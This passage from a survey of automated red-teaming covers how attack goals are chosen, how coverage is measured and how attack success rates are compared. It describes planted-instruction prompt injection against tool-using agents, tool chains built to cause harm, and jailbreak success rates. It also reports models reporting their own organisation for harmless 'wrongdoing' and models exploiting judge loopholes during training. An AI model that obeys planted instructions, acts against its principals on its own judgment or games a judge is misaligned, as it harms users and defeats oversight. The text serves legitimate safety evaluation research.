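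*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) penalises repetition with nearly the same two measures, but also rewards the attacker model for preserving the meaning of the request it starts from. The starting requests are 200 HarmBench goals, each combined with nine ways of disguising a request. Training raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 22% to 68%. The attacks may well have stayed varied, but by design they vary only in wording, not in the harm they request.

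One could reward variety in the target model's responses instead. Hong and colleagues compared their method with a version that did this and found that the prompts from that version were less diverse. They think it may keep returning to prompts it has already tried. However, varied responses could matter more than varied prompts for finding new harms, and the comparison measured only the diversity of the prompts.

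### Defining the harm after looking

All the methods so far must start with a judge that can already recognise failures. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object that if a classifier can recognise a failure, the developer could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, and red-teaming would add little. Hong and colleagues disagree about filtering outputs, because a filtered model may have to generate several responses before one passes, and sometimes none will. Both arguments have some force, but only the first gives a reason to look for failures that no classifier yet recognises.

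Casper and colleagues therefore reverse the usual order. In their main experiment, the target was the version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, and the broad aim was to make it state falsehoods. The work had three steps:

1. Explore. They prompted the model for interesting facts, filtered out text that didn't look like a factual claim, and grouped the remaining sentences by their vectors. Sampling evenly from the groups gave 20,000 varied statements.
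2. Establish. Two people labelled each statement, and the researchers trained classifiers on the labels. They had planned on true and false, but many statements were opinions, vague or obscure, so they added a third label, "neither".
3. Exploit. They trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning to draw out statements that the new classifiers considered false, with a second reward for diversity.

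The classifiers rated 30% of the original statements as false, compared with 74% of those the attacker model elicited. The attacker's prompts were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia, although nobody had told it to look for political misinformation. It could hardly have copied the subject from the labelled data, since none of the statements labelled false mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats.

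This is the clearest case in the literature of a search finding an attack goal that its designers had not written down. The evidence that GPT-3 often stated falsehoods about the subject is weaker than the evidence that the search found it. The 74% figure comes from the classifiers' labels, and on a validation set the classifiers detected only 44% of the statements that people had labelled false. Many of the published responses are also garbled, and it's hard to tell what they claim.

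The labels used to train the classifiers were essential. When Casper and colleagues used an existing dataset of true and false claims, the attacker model reached a 95% success rate, but with toxic and violent text that was neither true nor false. Labels from ChatGPT failed in a similar way. Labels from people who had looked at this particular model's output gave the search a definition that was harder to exploit.

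Casper and colleagues still chose the broad aim. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2, they looked for toxic text and used an existing toxicity classifier instead of people, so it could not have discovered a new definition of toxicity. They leave to future work the hardest case, in which testers have no idea beforehand what the failures might be.

### Agents that investigate

Newer tools replace the fixed training loop with a language model that plans its own investigation, though they vary widely in how open-ended that investigation is.

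Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trains what it calls investigator agents. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues give the agent a behaviour to draw out of the target model, either as an exact string or as a description that a judge can check. Because a person has already named the behaviour, the agent is searching over wordings, though it may find a prompt that no person would have thought of.

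Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, also starts with a description of one behaviour. It then generates many new scenarios in which that behaviour could appear, runs them and has a judge score the results. Because it tests for a behaviour described in advance, Bloom suits a developer who already suspects a fault and wants to know how common it is.

Petri, which Anthropic released two months earlier, starts instead from a situation to explore, which a person describes in seed instructions. An auditor agent then plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, and a judge scores the whole conversation on a range of dimensions such as deception. These dimensions are also written in advance, but they are broad, and people read the worst-scoring conversations.

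Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some models tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the organisation they were working for, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A list of harmful requests would miss this behaviour because nobody requests it. But Anthropic had already described models reporting wrongdoing earlier in 2025, and it tested the harmless cases as a deliberate follow-up. The seed instructions gave the agent situations to explore, and the agent and its readers worked out how the models behaved in them.

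### Following the connections between tools

For an agent with hundreds of tools, a language model that proposes scenarios will tend to suggest familiar combinations. Jung and colleagues built X-AgentRed to avoid this, by choosing the sequence of tools before anyone writes a story around it:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the description of each tool. It records what the tool needs before it can run, what the tool changes, and which of ten kinds of harm it could cause.
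2. The software links one tool to another if the first can supply something that the second needs. Creating a document, for example, makes it possible to share one.
3. It picks a kind of harm and a tool that could cause it, then follows the links backwards at random to build a path.
4. Claude writes a harmless user request and a starting situation in which the path could lead to the harm. It chooses the cause from a list of twelve, which includes planted instructions and misused permissions.
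5. After a test, the software swaps some of the tools in a path that caused harm, or repairs the step at which a failed path got stuck.

The 914 tools have 29,367 links, or about 32 per tool. If the links were spread evenly, there would be roughly

$$914\times 32^4\approx 10^9$$

linked sequences of five calls. That is still far too many to test, but it is several hundred thousand times fewer than the $6\times10^{14}$ sequences without the links.

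Across four models from 2026, an average of 19.2% of X-AgentRed's scenarios ended in harm. The rate was 10.5% for STAC, in which a language model chains harmless-looking calls, and 2.7% for TRACE, which splits a harmful task into smaller ones. X-AgentRed also used 41.5% of the available tools, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. Choosing paths from the links seems to help the search find ones that a language model would not suggest.

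The search's 192 harmful scenarios followed 190 different planned paths, but Jung and colleagues caution that their measures describe the structure of the paths and do not count separate causes. In step 5, the software deliberately keeps the part of the path that caused the harm, so a new path may repeat the same fault with, for example, a different calendar tool. These variations ended in harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for random paths, as one would expect if they reused a known weakness. The search also did not improve steadily as it learned. Averaged over the four models, the rates of harm in the five rounds were 16.5%, 24%, 16%, 19% and 20.5%.

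The ten kinds of harm limit where a path can end, so a tool whose only danger lies outside them would never become the target in step 3. But the final judges check for any material harm, so an unplanned harm could still count.

### Returning to promising states

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) adapted Go-Explore, a reinforcement learning algorithm that records the states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Their target was an agent with 12 tools running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. They planted malicious instructions in some of the files the agent could read, and the search looked for sequences of actions in which the agent obeyed them.

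Bhatt and colleagues' summary lists only 13 verified attacks over 28 runs. An attack was verified if a planted instruction led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. The detectors fired much more often, but 70% to 90% of their alerts were false. The total is also uncertain, because the paper reports up to 54 attacks in a later experiment and does not reconcile the two figures.

The random seed affected the results more than the design of the search did. With one method of telling states apart, five runs that differed only in their seed produced 23 alerts, an average of 4.6 per run, but 16 of them came from a single run. Extra rewards for promising behaviour made the results worse. When Bhatt and colleagues used these rewards alone, they got 18 alerts but no verified attacks. Combining all three of their improvements produced no alerts.

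The most relevant result for unlisted harms is that increasing the number of agents running at once from 20 to 100 produced many more attacks, but no new types beyond the four already found. This could mean that the agent being tested had only four weaknesses. Or the detectors and planted instructions may have allowed for few other types, since an attack that sets off no detector does not count, however dangerous it is. In that case, more computing power would not help.

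### Ranking the methods by what people supply

The table puts the methods in order, from those that receive the most specific goal to those that receive the least.

| Method | What people fix in advance | What the search can choose |
|---|---|---|
| TriPlay-RL | 200 HarmBench goals | The wording |
| Investigator agents | One behaviour, as a string or a description | The prompt that produces it |
| Bloom | A description of one behaviour | The scenario |
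| Go-Explore | Planted instructions and a set of detectors | The sequence of actions |
| Rainbow Teaming and the later grids with risk categories | 8 to 14 risk categories and a list of styles | The goal within a category |
| X-AgentRed | Ten kinds of harm and 12 causes | The tools, the user's request and the situation |
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | A toxicity classifier | Any prompt that raises the score |
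| Petri | Situations to explore and broad scoring dimensions | What happens in each situation |
| Explore, Establish, Exploit | A broad aim, such as falsehood | The kind of failure, which people then define |

The order of neighbouring methods is debatable. A toxicity classifier, for example, covers a narrower range of harm than a list of ten kinds, but it restricts the search's questions less. AutoRedTeamer and Jailbreak-Zero, which start from a category or a policy, would rank alongside Rainbow Teaming, and the OpenAI generator that produced its own goals from two examples would rank somewhere below them.

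The methods near the bottom need less human work before the search and more afterwards. Casper and colleagues, for example, did not write a list of falsehoods, but they paid for 40,000 labels.

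## How can coverage be measured and results compared when the goals keep changing?

A red-teaming search that starts without a fixed list of harmful goals can produce thousands of successful test cases. The tester then has to work out how much of the range of possible harmful goals those cases cover, and whether a later run with different goals did better or worse.

### What the coverage measures count

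Testers mostly measure coverage in four ways. Each figure can rise even if the search finds no new kind of harm.

| Measure | What it counts | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Categories reached | Risk categories with at least one success, or some higher minimum | Broad categories, or one false success in each |
| Distance between embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) | How far apart the test cases lie | New styles and settings for the same request |
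| Topic clusters | Groups of similar test cases | A stricter definition of "similar", or simply more successes |
| Human review | Finds that a person considers distinct | Splitting one fault into several finds |

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories a run reached, so six successes are enough for a perfect score. *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests agents for prompt injection, also considers how evenly the successes are spread. If $p_k$ is the share of successes in category $k$ and there are $K$ categories, its two indices are

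$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^2\qquad\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

The Gini–Simpson index $D$ is the chance that two successes picked at random belong to different categories. The normalised entropy $H$ reaches 1 only if the successes are spread evenly over all $K$. In an invented example with 100 successes and ten categories, the measures disagree:

| How the 100 successes are spread | Categories reached | $D$ | $H$ |
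|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in one category, 1 in each of the others | 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 20 in each of five categories | 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10 in each of ten categories | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The plain count gives the first run the maximum score, and $D$ makes the second run look almost as good as the third. It therefore makes sense to report all three figures, but none of them accounts for harms outside the ten categories.

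Diversity measures based on embeddings don't need categories, but differences in style easily distort them. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the usual measure on jailbreak prompts whose topics and templates they already knew. Sets with many topics in one template scored between 21 and 27 (higher means more diverse), while sets with one topic in many templates scored between 26 and 50. The measure would therefore usually have ranked the single-topic sets as more diverse. A measure of word overlap had the same flaw, yet *PersonaTeaming* still uses word overlap as its main diversity score, for consistency with earlier work.

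Ding and colleagues propose taking the vectors from a safety classifier, which has learned to tell harms apart. With vectors from a small version of Llama Guard 3, many-topic sets scored 11 to 15 and one-topic sets scored 3 to 5. But with vectors from two other classifiers, some one-topic sets scored higher than some many-topic sets, so the result depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Llama Guard's vectors may also fail to separate harms that its policies don't cover.

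Cluster counts, like Jailbreak-Zero's, depend on how finely the software separates topics. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) sorted coding-agent failures from at most 1,033 sessions into 538 clusters. Each cluster held fewer than two failures on average, so a slightly looser definition of a cluster could change the count considerably.

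Human reviewers can judge whether two findings are the same fault, but they need a rule for what counts as the same, and they can't read every test case. Human review probably works best on a random sample, as a check on the automatic measures.

### Estimating what the search has not found

The topics that turned up only once give an idea of how much a run has missed. If $n_1$ of $N$ successes belong to such topics, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will belong to a new topic is

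$$\hat{M}=\frac{n_1}{N}$$

For example, if 80 of 1,000 successes belong to topics found only once, about 8% of further successes should belong to new topics. This is because, if each success is removed in turn, its topic is missing from the other 999 in exactly 80 cases, and a further success should be new about as often. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018), which uses it to estimate the remaining risk in software testing.

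The estimate is rough for a sample of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution of topics. With probability $1-\gamma$, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 1,000 successes and 95% confidence, this is about 16 percentage points, so the true figure could be between zero and 24%. *STADS* cites a mean squared error below $1/N$, so the typical error is much smaller, about three points at most.

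The 8% is a share of future finds, so the tester can't use it to work out whether the search has missed one common topic or thousands of rare ones. It also reflects only what this generator tends to produce against this target model, and excludes any goal the generator never proposes. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes the risk that an attacker model exploits only a few high-scoring attacks. Such a model might soon stop finding new topics, and the estimate would fall towards zero even though most of the goal space remained untested. Running a second, quite different generator would help distinguish a thorough search from a narrow one.

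The method also assumes that successes are independent. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* reports errors when applying it to word sequences, and suggests that they arise because words come in clumps. Red-teaming successes clump too, because many searches rework whatever has just succeeded. Suppose a search starts from 100 goals on different topics and finds ten variations of each. No topic occurs only once, so the estimate is zero, even though every new starting goal has led to a new topic. Counting one success per starting goal would give an estimate of 100%.

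Stopping as soon as the estimate looks low causes another problem, because the tester will tend to stop on a lucky day. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. It works like a bet that fewer than a share $u$ of sessions will show a new kind of failure. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after each session the software multiplies it by

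$$1+\lambda(u-z)$$

where $z$ is 1 if the session showed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. As long as the true probability is $u$ or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the probability has fallen below $u$. With $u=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, this takes 62 sessions in a row with no new kind of failure. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, because early sessions often reveal new failures.

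On the coding data, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that fewer than 10% of further sessions would show a new kind of failure. Another version, in which a cheap judge did most of the labelling, needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions.

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds only if test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. That condition is realistic for a coding agent with a record of past requests, but much harder to meet in red-teaming, because nobody knows how often real attackers will pursue each goal.

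### When most of the finds are false

All these measures also depend on the judge. Suppose that a run has 10,000 test cases and 1% of them really succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Judge records a success | Judge records a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

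About 85% of the recorded successes (495 of 585) are false, and the measured ASR per test case is 5.9% instead of 1%. If half of the test cases had really succeeded, the same judge would have recorded 4,500 real successes and only 250 false ones.

The judge in this example is right about 95% of the test cases, so high agreement with people is not enough. *SIRAJ* (2025), which describes a red-teaming method for agents, reports that its judge agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 cases. That may be adequate when attacks often succeed, but not when they rarely do.

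Generated goals make these errors harder to control. Researchers can test the judge beforehand on labelled responses for a fixed list such as HarmBench, but a new goal has no labelled responses. False alarms can also make coverage look wider, because they may fall into many odd topics. If 400 of the 495 false alarms were each the only result in their topic, the Good–Turing estimate would be at least 68% (400 of 585), and the tester might conclude that the search had barely begun.

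If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the true success rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

With the example's TPR of 90% and FPR of 5%, the formula gives the correct 1%, but when successes are rare, small errors in the assumed FPR can change the result a lot. If the tester assumed an FPR of 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give 2.2%, and with 5.5% it would give 0.4%.

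Reading a sample of the flagged responses is more reliable. A person who read 100 of them would find about 15 real successes. Finding the ten successes that the judge missed would take much longer, because only about one in 940 unflagged responses is a success.

### How often judges err in practice

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest check of this kind, ran five attacks against four open models with 100 HarmBench goals. It then used StrongREJECT's judge to select responses that looked harmful. People read 6,642 of these and rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

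The researchers then balanced part of this sample so that people had rated half of the responses harmful, and tested four other judges on it. Many of their scores were close to chance. On plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a judge had already flagged every response in the sample, which left out most ordinary refusals, and those are easy to classify. But the goals came from HarmBench, so a judge can do badly even on familiar goals when the attack or the target model changes.

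There is less evidence about unfamiliar goals, and much of it comes from other fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge for software tasks that agreed with people on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety classifiers on policies from specialised fields. On one set of legal examples, Llama Guard 2 flagged every harmless example, while the original Llama Guard flagged none of them. The set has few examples per category, and the original Llama Guard's result is not necessarily good, because a classifier that never flags anything would also have no false alarms.

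Adding a second judge helps less than one might expect because judges can make the same mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a judge called Jev confidently classified 30 harmful responses as safe. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, but would have missed only about three if the two judges' errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found goals on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

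### Attacks that exploit the judge

An attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes without any intention to do so. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. If the judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.99995$$

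In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. This correction probably understates success on goals with many flagged responses, since only one of them has to be really harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

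Training can teach a model to exploit a judge more directly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge's verdict as the only reward for solving maths problems. One judge was designed to accept any answer outside the required box. One model began to exploit this loophole after 150 training steps and about 300 accepted answers. Another model left its answer unboxed only five times in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the loophole. An attacker model rewarded for novelty tries more kinds of output, so it may be more likely to find such a loophole.

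*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that raised its score without improving the explanations being judged. It began every explanation with a standard introduction full of terms that the judge scored highly.

A stricter reward can prevent some of this. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies the score for harm and detail by a score for meeting the goal, so a harmful response to some other request earns almost nothing. This removes the shortcut that let OpenAI's 2024 attacker model ignore its goals. But GPT-4.1 assigns all the scores, so an attacker model could still learn to exploit GPT-4.1's mistakes.

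### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each ASR is a valid measurement of its quantity. The researchers call the first condition conceptual coherence.

The first condition would be obvious in medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival after a new treatment with three-year survival after an old one. The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG made a similar mistake, because it used 392 responses per goal for Generation Exploitation and only one for GCG. GCG had tried 500 strings of characters for each goal during its search, so a fairer test could have used 392 of those.

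To define what an attack success rate (ASR) measures, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which distribution the goals come from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access to the target model. If any of these changes between two tests, a difference in ASR may not reflect any difference in safety.

The second condition can fail because of the goals or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues published in 2024. The requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high ASR on these requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

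Judge errors can also create a difference between equally safe models. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, attacks on two models really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | Real successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | True rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
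| Model B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge scored a jailbreak as successful on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it as successful on 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model and each attack.

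These conditions don't apply when the only goal of red-teaming is to show that a failure exists. If a search finds a new harm and a person confirms it, the finding is useful regardless of the ASR.

### Two runs with different goals

Suppose a company's generator writes new goals for every test. In March, attacks on the old model have an ASR of 30%, and in September, attacks on the new model have an ASR of 20%. The new model may be safer, but the goals may also have become harder. If attacks on a single model succeed on half of the easy goals and a tenth of the hard ones, the ASR is 30% on a set with equal numbers of each and 20% on a set where only a quarter are easy.

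The simplest solution is to run both the old and new models on both sets of goals and compare them within each set. This requires keeping the old model available. The comparison is still biased if the company kept only goals on which attacks had succeeded against the old model, because the set then concentrates on that model's weaknesses, and a new model with different weaknesses will look safer than it is. Selecting goals the same way against both models reduces this bias.

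Another option is to keep the generator fixed and let the goals change. Each run then takes a new random sample from the same distribution, so average success rates can be compared between runs. With 500 goals per run and one attempt at each, the margin of error on the difference between success rates of 30% and 20% would be about five percentage points. This method stops working if the generator learns between runs or is replaced by a newer language model, because either change alters the distribution.

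### What fixed lists do well

A fixed list avoids most of these problems. Anyone with the list, the judge and the settings can repeat the test, and HarmBench standardised its procedure for this purpose. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises static benchmarks for missing harms that develop over long interactions, but credits them with being fast, reproducible and increasingly standardised. Red-teaming campaigns, by contrast, are often run privately and published as short summaries that don't let other researchers reproduce the work.

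Fixed lists are also better at detecting small changes between versions of a model. Suppose an old version complies with four of 200 goals, and a new version complies with the same four and six more. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would be in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. With two different sets of 200 goals, the difference between complying with four and complying with ten could easily be due to chance. A fixed list also lets developers see which six goals changed and investigate them.

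A developer who has fixed a known fault needs to check for that exact fault again after every update. This check is called a regression test, and it doesn't require a list that covers the whole goal space. A goal generator might not return to the fault for months.

### Combining fixed and changing goals

A developer can combine these approaches. A fixed core of goals makes it possible to compare model versions and, if the developer publishes it, to compare companies. Generated goals can reveal harms that the core omits. A third set, which the developer keeps private or renews regularly, helps the developer check whether a good score on the core comes from training on it.

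A finding from the generated part can join the core as a regression test once a person has confirmed it. When the developer replaces some of the goals, they can run the same models on the old and new versions to see how much of a change in score comes from the goals. The ASRs of the three parts should be reported separately, because an average would change whenever the proportions of the parts did.

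Developers already do some of this, according to system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) and other documents they published in 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which is a regression test. It also used its latest attacker models for new rounds of automated red-teaming, which can find new attacks.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is good evidence of progress on those jailbreaks, but if testers found some of them by attacking earlier models, part of the gap may come from how the jailbreaks were selected. OpenAI also compared the two models on difficult requests from real users and human red-teamers, which can include goals that neither a policy writer nor a generator had produced.

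Anthropic also adds to and revises its tests. In February 2026, it kept its standard set of harmful requests and added a more difficult, experimental set. In June, for Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. In July, it introduced a set of multi-turn conversations about election integrity and ran it on both Claude Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8, which allowed the two to be compared. Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses.

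Revising an evaluation's categories can make older scores harder to compare with new ones. An unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, gives the model a harmless response rate of 97.84% on harmful requests, compared with about 99.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had added a category for illegal drugs, split one category and merged two others. As a hypothetical example, a model that scores 99.2% on each of 15 equally weighted categories would drop to 98.0% overall if a sixteenth were added on which it scored 80%. Some of the reported difference could have come from such changes, unless both models were tested on the same revised categories.

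Anthropic's behavioural audit combines fixed and generated material. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another unofficial summary, describes about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions per model, or about two per scenario. An investigator model conducts each conversation, and a separate model judges it on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. If the scenarios stay the same, the averages for different models are reasonably comparable, and the investigator can still follow up on anything unexpected. People still choose the starting situations, as they do for Petri.

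Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests because the goals and attacker models are private. Government safety institutes could help. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that the US and UK institutes review and register the methods of certain safety studies before data collection begins, with restricted access to sensitive details. Their proposal concerns experiments on how much a model helps people do harm, but an institute could similarly hold a private set of attack goals and use it to test models from several companies.
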